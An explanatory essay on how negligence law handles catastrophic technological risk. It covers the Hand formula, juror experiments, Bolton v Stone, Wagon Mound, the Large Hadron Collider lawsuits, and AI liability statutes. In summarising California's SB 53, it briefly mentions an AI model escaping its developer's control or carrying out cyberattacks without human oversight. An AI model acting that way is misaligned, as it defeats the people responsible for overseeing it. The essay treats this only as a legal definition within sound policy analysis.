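# Negligence law and catastrophic technological risk

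## What negligence law asks, and why catastrophes strain it

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. It belongs to tort law, the branch of civil law under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury, usually for money. Judges built most of tort law case by case, and in the United States it remains mainly state law (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

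Negligence law reaches widely because it rests on a very general duty. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, and that this duty applies by default. Negligence law therefore covers a new technology from the day it appears, before any legislature has acted. Lord Macmillan said in the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) that "the categories of negligence are never closed". The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki describes how the law has continued to expand since then.

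Courts developed the negligence standard for ordinary accidents, though, such as road collisions and injuries from defective products. These happen often and do limited damage, and the person at fault (or an insurer) can usually pay. A reactor meltdown or an escaped virus is a different sort of event, and it is unclear how well the same standard can govern it.

### The four things a claimant must prove

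A driver looks down at a phone, misses a red light and hits a pedestrian, breaking her leg. To win damages, the pedestrian must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of more likely than not. According to the UBC Wiki, courts have counted from two to five elements, but four is usual.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person against a given kind of harm. Motorists plainly owe one to pedestrians, but the duty does not extend to everyone whom carelessness injures. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his package, which held fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories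 of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains his view that people must guard against injuring those within the range of foreseeable risk, and that anyone outside that range has no claim, even if the carelessness hurt them. Duty also depends on the kind of harm. Courts readily recognise a duty not to cause bodily injury, but seldom one not to cause pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property. If an injured pedestrian is a singer and a concert hall loses a night's takings as a result, the hall will probably have to bear that loss itself.

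Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. The test is objective, so a nervous beginner who was doing his best is still in breach if a reasonable driver would have done better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a person can be at fault in tort without deserving moral blame. Merely taking a risk is not a breach. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is always somewhat dangerous but usually reasonable, whereas speeding at night down a winding residential road is not. Courts consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and how burdensome the precaution was, a comparison the Hand test expresses as an inequality. The driver looking at a phone clearly fails this test, since looking up takes no effort. If a statute bans phones at the wheel,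 van der Merwe and colleagues note, a court will often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

To prove causation, the pedestrian must show two things. The first is that she would have been unhurt if the driver had been paying attention. If she stepped out from behind a van so late that an alert driver would also have hit her, the driver's phone made no difference and her claim fails. The second is that the link between the carelessness and the injury was direct enough. This depends mostly on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated this kind of harm. A broken leg is foreseeable, but a resident three streets away who drops a vase at the sound of the ambulance will probably get nothing.

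The remaining element is damage. The pedestrian has medical bills, lost wages and pain, and a court will award money for all of them. A driver who reads the same message, runs the same light and hits nobody has been just as careless but owes nothing, because negligence liability requires harm. This causes few problems on the roads, where careless drivers hit things often enough for drivers to learn the consequences. But a technology that causes one accident every fifty years could operate with poor precautions for decades without injuring anyone who could sue.

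### Who decides

In the United States a jury usually decides whether the defendant was in breach, but the judge can keep a case from the jury by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or that the evidence could not support a finding of breach. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one familiar ground for a no-duty ruling is that liability in that category of case would have intolerable consequences for the community. In Britain a judge sitting alone almost always decides the whole case, including breach, and gives reasons.

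Companies can learn more from a British judgment, which sets out which precaution the defendant should have taken and why. An American jury normally returns a verdict without explaining it, so the next company in the same business knows that the defendant lost but has to guess which precautions would have been enough. Settlements reduce the guidance further. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and a settlement makes no law.

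### The ladder of fault

Negligence sits near the bottom of a ladder. Starting from the lowest rung:

- Strict liability needs no fault. A contractor who blasts with dynamite pays for the neighbour's cracked wall however careful the work was.
- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, like the glance at the phone.
- Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, say typing messages at twice the speed limit past a school. It can lift caps on damages and raise penalties.
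- Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. The driver found that morning that the brakes had failed, and set off anyway.
- Intent means aiming at the harm, as when the driver steers at the pedestrian.

Compensation is in principle the same at every level of fault, because it depends on the victim's loss. Greater fault raises the chance of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. The Congressional Research Service describes them as an exceptional response to particularly egregious behaviour. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that they generally require malice or recklessness, so an ordinarily negligent defendant does not face them.

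Whether a defendant was negligent or reckless depends largely on what it knew. A company may be negligent if it never noticed a danger, but it may well be reckless if it received an engineer's memo about the danger and did not act on it.

Unlike negligence, strict liability depends on the type of activity, regardless of how the defendant behaved. It applies to sellers of defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones like blasting that remain highly risky even when everyone takes care.

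### What the law is for

Lawyers who agree on all these rules still disagree about their purpose. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) names three aims: compensating people harmed by others, deterring excessive risk, and corrective justice, which means righting a wrong between the wrongdoer and the victim. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar list that ends with punishment.

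Compensation is the simplest of these. A driver who negligently does $3,000 of damage to a fence pays the owner $3,000, and the owner is back where she started.

Deterrence aims to influence future conduct. Suppose a company expects to pay $100 for harm its activity does to others. It will spend $90 on a precaution that removes the danger but will refuse to spend $110. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to argue that strict liability and negligence give a rational defendant the same reasons to take precautions. The two rules differ over who bears the loss from accidents that were not worth preventing. The defendant bears it under strict liability, and the victim bears it under negligence.

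Justice between the parties explains better than deterrence why the pedestrian sues the driver who hit her, and not whoever in the city could reduce road accidents most cheaply. On the corrective justice view, the driver has wronged her and so has a duty to repair the loss. A rival account, civil recourse theory, holds that the wrong gives her a power to demand redress, which she may choose not to use. The aims of negligence law can be separated, as in New Zealand, where an accident scheme pays injured people from a common fund in place of the lawsuit. A victim there can receive the money without ever calling the person responsible to account.

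Ramakrishnan believes that ideas of justice between the parties lie at the core of tort doctrine, but he finds it plausible that with truly gigantic risks, such as biological catastrophe, preventing harm matters far more than what one litigant owes another. That seems right, because money can compensate tolerably well for a broken leg but not for a pandemic. In such cases, negligence law should therefore be judged mainly by whether the prospect of paying damages made anyone more careful beforehand.

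### Catastrophic risk

Here, catastrophic risk means a low probability of harm on a scale that may exceed any defendant's assets. The definition includes the risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor that will very probably never have one. It excludes road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide, because they are individually small, frequent and insurable.

Legislators need a more measurable definition, and recent American statutes on AI set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion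 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

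The 50-person threshold is a legislative choice, and an earlier draft of the Californian bill set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Some defendants might be able to pay a billion dollars. SB 53 counts a company as a "large" frontier developer once its group's annual revenue passes $500 million, so damage at the threshold might bankrupt the smallest such company, while the richest could pay for it. Ramakrishnan gives a more extreme example, in which a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets runs a one per cent risk of causing a trillion dollars of property damage. The company might well be able to cover the expected loss of $10 billion, but the actual loss would exceed its assets.

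Both statutes also borrow from negligence law. They cover only foreseeable risks, which excludes dangers that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats a Californian finding that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A jury could apply that standard, but it would still have to decide how much care is proportionate when the potential harm is enormous and its probability is tiny. This is one of several difficulties in extending a claim like the pedestrian's to catastrophic risks. The cases, from shipping to AI, raise five questions about such claims.

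- What does reasonable care require when nobody knows the probability? Insurers can count collisions at a junction, and there is no such record for an accident that has never happened.
- Will a court call the event foreseeable? van der Merwe and colleagues find the concept nebulous and pliable in practice, and Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that AI companies often say they cannot know how their systems reached a harmful decision.
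- What good is a judgment against a defendant who cannot pay it? Bankruptcy is the most a company can lose, so damages beyond that point add nothing to its reasons for care, a weakness that lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.
- How much of the loss lies outside the duty? A disaster that shuts a coastline or a cattle market can ruin businesses it never physically touches, and much of that is pure economic loss.
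- Who sues if nobody is left? No lawsuit follows human extinction, as Weil points out, and he groups that case with harms too large for any company or insurer to cover under the name of uninsurable risk.

### Liability afterwards, regulation beforehand

Ex ante regulation uses rules, licences or inspections that apply before any harm occurs, instead of waiting for harm as negligence law does. Drivers face both. The driver with the phone was sued after he caused harm, but he already had to pass a test and carry insurance, and a police officer could have fined him at the previous junction, when nobody had been hurt.

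Regulation is attractive for catastrophic risk because an inspector can act before anyone is harmed, and whether or not the company could pay damages. But regulators must know in advance what to require, which van der Merwe and colleagues give as one reason to keep liability. A court can examine one accident with the facts in front of it, while a regulator has to keep its rules up to date with an industry that understands the technology better than it does. Companies may also find it harder to capture dozens of courts than one agency. And liability can push a company to do more than regulations require, because courts normally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence.

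But courts are slow, and years or even decades can separate a claim from a final judgment. Fathom sympathises with the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose reasonable safety tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It doubts that the verdict would tell companies much about what care required by the time it arrived. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that liability's deterrent effect depends on the defendant's own estimate of the danger, so it is weakest for the companies that most underrate their risks, which may be the ones that rush ahead.

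A worse problem is that a written warning like the engineer's memo can help a claimant prove fault, which gives a company a reason not to commission the study that would produce one. Ramakrishnan considers this a general defect of liability that is especially troubling in AI, where outsiders depend on developers to find out what the risks are. Legislatures could reduce the problem, for instance by allowing extra damages when a company failed to investigate or disclose the harm it had done, but he doubts any such change would be enough.

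He defends negligence as the main basis of tort liability for AI developers, so the doubt does not come from hostility to the doctrine. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he wanted the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks and to give independent parties the power to verify that they had done so.

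## Weighing precaution against risk: the Carroll Towing case

The best-known American formula for reasonable care comes from a case about the sinking of a flour barge in New York Harbor in January 1944. The *Anna C*, owned by the Conners Marine Company, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. A tug called the *Carroll* came to fetch a barge from the next pier, but a line between the two groups of barges blocked its way. The tug's captain sent two men to check the moorings and then throw off the line. They adjusted the *Anna C*'s ropes to their satisfaction, but soon after they threw off the line, all six barges broke loose. Wind and tide carried them into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C* near the bottom. The barge tipped over, dumped its flour and sank.

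Two tugs with pumps had come to help, and they could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had known it was leaking. Nobody did, because the bargee, who looked after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the companies behind the tug argued that Conners should share the loss because it had left its barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the collision and the sinking separately. The bargee could not have prevented the collision, since the men from the tug would have ignored any protest, so Conners recovered that damage in full. But the bargee could have noticed the leak and called for help. If his absence was a fault, Conners would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

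Hand reviewed thirteen earlier cases about unattended vessels, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule. His own court had blamed a vessel whose bargee went ashore for breakfast, and had excused another whose bargee was away from nine until half past one. Hand thought there could be no general rule, because the danger varied with the place and the weather. The owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He wrote that liability depends on "whether B is less than L multiplied by P".

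Hand put no figures on any of them. The harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and wartime traffic kept crews constantly moving barges in and out, so it was easy to foresee that someone in a hurry would do the job badly. But Hand also accepted that a bargee could not be required to stay aboard all the time. He held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

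### One precaution at a time

The test follows from comparing two totals. Suppose an accident would cost L, and its probability is p₀ without a precaution and p₁ with it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p₀ × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p₁ × L, but somebody has to pay B. The precaution reduces the total cost if

B + p₁ × L < p₀ × L, which is the same as B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

P in the Hand test is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. Weil reads it this way in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (2023) because reasonable precautions seldom reduce that probability to zero.

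A court should assess precautions one at a time. Suppose a daytime bargee costs $10 a day and cuts the daily chance of a $25,000 sinking from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That saves $20 in expected losses, so doing without him is negligent. Adding a night bargee costs another $10 but only cuts the remaining chance from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which saves $2.50. An owner who hires only the daytime bargee has therefore taken reasonable care. If a court assessed the two together, it would see a $20 cost and a $22.50 saving, and the night bargee would seem worthwhile even though he costs more than he saves.

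Real cases rarely come with such figures. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, *Yale Law Journal*, 2025) describes one from 1988 that did. The Zapata Corporation had lost money to forged cheques and argued that its bank should have examined every signature instead of a random sample. That would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and caught few extra forgeries, if any, so the bank won. Hand acknowledged in 1949 that it would often be impossible to quantify any of the three factors.

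### When the whole industry is careless

A company that has left out a precaution often points out that nobody else in the business takes it either. Hand (1932) dealt with that defence in *The T. J. Hooper*, fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. The case concerned two tugs that left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York in March 1928, each towing three coal barges. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its tow. Radio forecasts from Arlington had predicted stronger winds. Four other tows put in to the breakwater, at least three of them after receiving the forecast or something like it. The crews of the two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radios aboard were their own, and those did not work.

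Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand found the tugs liable anyway, since a reliable set cost little and offered great protection. In a passage reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care but never the measure of it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He did not strictly need to go so far, because the trade had no settled custom about radios, but the rule has lasted. Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

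That rule matters a great deal for rare disasters. Tug owners lose barges often enough to learn which habits are dangerous, but an industry that has never had its worst accident may just have been lucky. Jurors may still be inclined to trust custom. In two experiments that Jaeger published in 2021, 210 people judged negligence cases after being told B, P, L and what share of people took the precaution. Custom affected their judgments, but whether the precaution was worth its cost did not.

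### A trillion-dollar loss

Suppose a company could spend $50 million a year on a precaution that eliminates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss, P × L, is $100 million a year, twice the cost of the precaution, so omitting it is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, P × L is only $10 million and omitting the precaution is reasonable. The threshold is a chance of 1 in 20,000, where P × L equals the $50 million cost.

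Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented accident that finely. If the risk is the same every year, a company would need about 60,000 accident-free years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual chance was below 1 in 20,000. A thousand accident-free years would still be consistent with an annual chance as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean an expected loss of $3 billion a year. Experts have to estimate the probability from models and analogies instead, and two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

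A jury might find two experts equally believable when the claimant's expert puts the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 and the company's puts it at 1 in 100,000. The claimant has then arguably failed to prove breach on the balance of probabilities, because the precaution is as likely as not to have been a waste of money. But the jury could also average the two estimates, on the ground that a probability already expresses uncertainty. The average is 5.5 in 100,000, which makes P × L $55 million. That is more than the precaution would have cost, so on this approach the company was negligent. Hand did not have to choose between these approaches because he used no numbers.

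The difficulty disappears if the precaution is cheap. If it costs $100,000 a year, the company is negligent on both experts' figures, and on any other estimate above 1 in 10 million. The Hand test can thus decide some catastrophic cases easily, as it did the barge case, where keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden. It is far less useful when the precaution is expensive and the danger is remote.

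### The Kantian alternative

Some legal philosophers reject the comparison altogether. They start from Kant's idea that everyone has an equal right to freedom, and conclude that nobody may expose others to a significant risk without their consent, however expensive the risk is to avoid. Jaeger identifies Ernest Weinrib and Richard Wright as leading exponents of this view. In its strongest versions, the cost of precautions (B) is irrelevant, and a company that cannot run its plant without significant danger to the neighbours should not run it. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, said much the same about cricket grounds in 1951. Softer versions excuse a defendant if the cost of precautions would be out of all proportion to the risk, which resembles the "gross disproportion" rule in British safety regulation.

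This philosophical theory also has some support in case law. The legal historian Gary Schwartz studied nineteenth-century tort opinions from New Hampshire and California and found none in which expense alone excused a defendant for omitting a particular precaution.

Defenders of the economic approach reply that the Kantians never say where the threshold lies. Under the Hand test a court compares two quantities, but "significant" could fall anywhere on a scale, and according to Jaeger no Kantian writer has tried to put a number on it. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because significance might depend on P and L together or mainly on P. The 1 in 100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss amounts to an expected loss of $10 million a year, which looks significant, but many people would ignore a probability that low. One Kantian could therefore ban the activity while another allowed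 it without any precautions.

### What ordinary people count as unreasonable

Both camps also claim to describe how negligence law works in practice. In the United States, how it works depends heavily on jurors, who get very little instruction on what counts as reasonable. Jaeger therefore ran five experiments with 1,046 American adults. Each participant read one short case that stated B, P and L in plain language, then rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent.

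In the first experiment, a farmer uses a cheap method that risks a landslide, and a landslide destroys his neighbour's barn. The safer method would have cost either $6 or $100,000 more. The chance of a landslide was either 0.2 per cent or 20 per cent, and the barn was worth either $4,000 or $400,000. Jaeger chose the figures so that the low B was always less than P × L and the high B always more. Someone who applied only the Hand test would therefore respond to changes in B and ignore changes in P or L.

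The second and third experiments concerned a cricket ball that injures someone in a park because the owner of the ground has not put up netting. The owner was an individual in the second and a company in the third. The fourth used the farmers scenario again, with B and P each varying by a factor of 100. The fifth was the same as the fourth, except that participants also learned which farming method a cost-benefit analysis favoured. The average ratings were as follows.

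| Experiment | Low B / high B | High P / low P | High L / low L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landslide | 5.95 / 4.35 | 5.63 / 4.67 | No significant effect |
| 2. Cricket, individual owner | 7.00 / 6.17 | 6.82 / 6.35 | 6.96 / 6.21 |
| 3. Cricket, company | No significant effect | 7.16 / 6.47 | No significant effect |
| 4. Landslide, new figures | 5.51 / 4.72 | 5.82 / 4.41 | Not tested separately |
| 5. Landslide, sums provided | 6.26 / 4.95 | 6.07 / 5.13 | Not tested separately |

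People cared whether the precaution was worth its cost, at least when the defendant was an individual. But a higher probability of harm (P) made them harsher in every experiment, whether or not the precaution was worth it. In one version of the first experiment, a farmer did not spend $100,000 to remove a 20 per cent chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. Of those who read it, 44 per cent thought the farmer negligent. The results do not show that P mattered more than the burden of precaution (B). In the fourth experiment, which was designed to compare the two fairly, the difference between their effects was not statistically significant.

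Bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain P's extra influence, which persisted in the fifth experiment even though participants were given the answer. Jaeger suggests two other explanations. The first, which is Kantian, is that a person who makes harm to someone else nearly certain is using the victim as a means to an end, whether the harm is a bruise or a death. The second is that people may judge defendants the way they judge losses. Most people would rather take a 45 per cent chance of losing $6,000 than a 90 per cent chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. If they see a likely small loss as worse than an unlikely large one, they may also judge the defendant who risks it more harshly. Participants may not realise that they give P more weight, because they rated it as significantly more influential than L only in the fifth experiment.

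The experiments were a poor substitute for a trial because participants read only a few hundred words on a screen, judged alone with nothing at stake, and had exact figures that jurors almost never get. Jaeger cites research in which written cases gave similar results to more realistic simulations, and in which juries tended to follow the majority's initial leaning, so the method has some value. Still, B, P and L never explained more than 21 per cent of the variation in ratings. In the second experiment, 69 per cent of participants found negligence even when the netting was expensive and any injury was unlikely and minor, a case in which economists and Kantians would both excuse the defendant.

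The experiments also did not test catastrophic risks. The lowest probability was 0.2 per cent, the largest loss was $400,000, and Jaeger left out deaths because he expected people to resist pricing them. Any conclusion about rare, vast harms is therefore an extrapolation. If the pattern continued, jurors would be more lenient than the Hand test towards a company that ran a tiny risk of an enormous loss, because the low probability would reassure them and the size of the loss would not fully make up for it. But thousands of deaths might weigh on jurors in a way that property damage does not. A real jury would also hear the case after the disaster, when hindsight bias makes an accident seem more likely than it did beforehand.

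Much could depend on how lawyers present the probability of harm. Jaeger notes that a 0.1 per cent annual risk to each of 100,000 users is also 100 expected injuries a year, and thinks claimants would do better to cite the injuries. Lawyers could do something similar with disasters. If each of 40 plants has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 50 years is almost one in five, though the annual figure for each plant sounds remote.

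### Adding up losses across people

Catastrophes have many victims, and the companies that cause them usually have many owners. The standard approach is to add up all the burdens and all the expected losses, then compare the totals. Atiq (2026) argues in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* that this can be unfair to individuals. In one of his examples, a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10 per cent risk of $10,000 of damage to the property of a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, a dollar less than the precaution would cost, so the company is not liable. But the cost would be split among 100 shareholders at $10.01 each, while the resident bears the entire expected loss alone. Any shareholder who might have to swap places with the resident would gladly pay the $10.01.

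Atiq proposes that courts compare individuals first, starting with whoever bears the largest burden and whoever faces the largest expected loss. If one of them has much more at stake, that comparison decides the case. If their stakes are roughly equal, the court moves on to the next pair, and it compares totals only if every pair is roughly equal. He considers this compatible with Carroll Towing, where Hand weighed one owner's burden against a single injury and so had no burdens or losses to total.

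Atiq also thinks it explains the verdict against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a low-speed collision. Ford had told regulators that safety changes at $11 a car would cost the industry $137 million and prevent deaths and burns valued at only $49.5 million. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. Atiq uses a higher value for a young person's life and puts one buyer's expected loss at $17.50 or more, which exceeds even the full $11.

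An economist could reply that this method allows harms that are small for each person but large in total. In Atiq's own example, a woman sells envelopes to about a million people, each of whom runs a 1 per cent risk of a paper cut costing $1. A safer design would cost her $10,000, just under the buyers' combined expected losses. Atiq doubts that she does wrong by keeping the old design, because no single buyer has anything like $10,000 at stake. He accepts, though, that a regulator might reasonably require the safer one.

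Many catastrophic risks are like the envelopes. If the trillion-dollar loss were spread evenly over 100 million people, each would lose $10,000, which at odds of 1 in 10,000 is an expected loss of $1 per person. If one owner must pay the $50 million for the precaution, Atiq's method favours the owner, even though the total expected loss of $100 million is twice the cost. If a million shareholders pay $50 each, a court might well treat the individual stakes on the two sides as roughly equal, compare the totals and find negligence. It is hard to see why the protection of 100 million people should depend on how many shareholders a company has.

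### Who pays for reasonable risks

Weil objects that even if courts measured everything correctly, negligence law would leave victims to bear the loss from accidents that were not worth preventing. If the annual chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, the company in the trillion-dollar example saves $50 million a year by skipping the precaution, while other people bear an expected loss of $10 million a year.

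Weil objects on economic grounds that this subsidizes dangerous activities. A careful driver still endangers pedestrians, but has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip, or whether to make it in an SUV or a small car. Courts could in principle ask whether the trip was worth making, but they don't, because they have no good way of finding out what it was worth to the driver.

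The Hand test can also discourage useful activity, as Weil shows with an example from other scholars. A factory makes $1,000 at low output and does $110 of harm to its neighbours. At high output it makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm. A taller smokestack would prevent all the harm for $120. At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm, so the factory need not build it and keeps its $1,000. At high output the smokestack costs less than the harm, so the factory would have to build it and would keep only $980. The factory therefore chooses low output, and the overall benefit after subtracting the neighbours' losses is $890 instead of $980.

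Under strict liability, a company would take all these losses into account because it would have to pay for them. William Landes and Richard Posner, prominent defenders of the Hand test, concede that negligence allows too much risky activity by injurers. They reply that strict liability would encourage too much risky activity by victims, who would have less reason to avoid danger if they expected compensation. Weil gives this some weight. He would keep the Hand test for people who chose to deal with the defendant. For outsiders, he proposes a rule that, when neither side was careless, considers how both contributed to the risk.

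Landes and Posner's reply seems weaker for catastrophes than for road accidents. People can choose not to build a house beside a reactor, but they can do much less to avoid an escaped virus, so the promise of compensation would probably change their behaviour very little.

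## Risks too small to count: a cricket ball, an oil spill and particle colliders

Nobody can take precautions against every accident they can imagine. The Hand test excuses a defendant from almost any precaution if the accident is improbable enough and the loss would be modest. British judges asked when a reasonable person would ignore a small risk, and they worked out most of the answer in two cases, one about a cricket ball and the other about an oil spill.

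### Six balls in thirty years

On 9 August 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. A batsman at the neighbouring ground had driven it just under 100 yards, over a fence that rose 17 feet above the pitch. She sued the club in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Her lawyers argued that even one earlier ball in the road should have warned the club, and there had been about six in some thirty years, though accounts of the period range from 28 to 38 years. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years agreed that they had never seen such a hit on that ground.

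The trial judge found for the club, the Court of Appeal found for Miss Stone, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the club. The club knew that a ball might leave the ground and hit someone, but Lord Porter did not think that was enough. He required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Otherwise, he wrote, nobody could safely drive a car.

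Lord Reid agreed that an accident was foreseeable but very unlikely. The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock* describes his view that the law should not depart from what guides ordinary careful people. He asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have done nothing. The answer depended on how likely the ball was to hit someone and how badly it might hurt them. He did not think the difficulty of precautions should count, and he held that the club should not play there if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

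The New Oxford Companion to Law's entry on *Bolton v Stone (1951)* reports that the cricket club seems to have let Miss Stone keep the damages she had won in the Court of Appeal. *Bolton v Stone* is still good law, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) notes that the English High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020.

### Oil on the water

Lord Reid returned to the subject in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. A ship's crew had carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour and then sailed away. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. According to LawTeacher's *Overseas Tankship v Miller Steamship (Wagon Mound Case)* (2021), sparks lit some cotton debris in the oil, and the fire severely damaged the dock and several boats.

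Furnace oil floating on water is very hard to light, and the trial judge thought the chance so small that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council reversed him because, as PastPaperHero's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty Ltd* explains, a reasonable chief engineer would have recognised the risk. The cricket club also knew of a small risk, but it had a good reason to accept it, because removing it would have meant a much higher fence or no cricket. There was no such reason to discharge the oil, which was an offence and a waste of fuel, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person neglects even a very small risk only for some valid reason, such as considerable expense.

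The two cases together give a workable rule. A reasonable person can dismiss a far-fetched danger. If the danger is real but very unlikely, the defendant needs a good reason to leave it alone, usually that removing it would cost too much. In Lord Reid's view, at least, expense does not justify leaving a substantial danger in place.

Lord Reid was considering harm to one pedestrian and a few ships. But he counted the seriousness of the injury as well as its probability, so a chance that is negligible for a cricket ball might not be negligible for an accident that kills everyone. Litigants have asked courts to consider the risk of such an accident.

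### How a collider might destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built it to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. In March 2008, a few months before the planned start, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. The judge listed their three fears in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). The collisions might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter. They might also create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, that would set off another runaway reaction.

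Physicists had long replied that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply, and the Moon has survived. But anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might fly straight through a planet, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could leave something slow enough to stay.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) recounts how physicists' answer to the worry about black holes also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer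 of the theory cast doubt on it.

In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a more careful, layered argument, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) summarise in *Probing the Improbable*. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays had made, evidently without harm. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

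### Why the lawsuit failed

The Hawaiian court did not decide whether any of this was right. Sancho and Wagner wanted an injunction, a court order to stop, under the National Environmental Policy Act. The act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before going ahead. Sancho and Wagner were not suing in negligence, since nobody had yet suffered any damage.

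Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in September 2008 because the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in the political process.

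Wagner's appeal failed in 2010 for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short ruling. A claimant must show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges held that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear. They added that CERN controlled the collider and was not a party to the case, so an order against the American agencies would not have stopped the collider. Claims in Europe also failed. Swiss courts dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a brief email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

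The case still bears on negligence. No lawsuit can follow extinction, so a court that wants to apply a standard of reasonable care to that risk must do so beforehand. It will have to decide whether the threat is credible or far-fetched, a question the appeal judges answered in a few lines without discussing physics.

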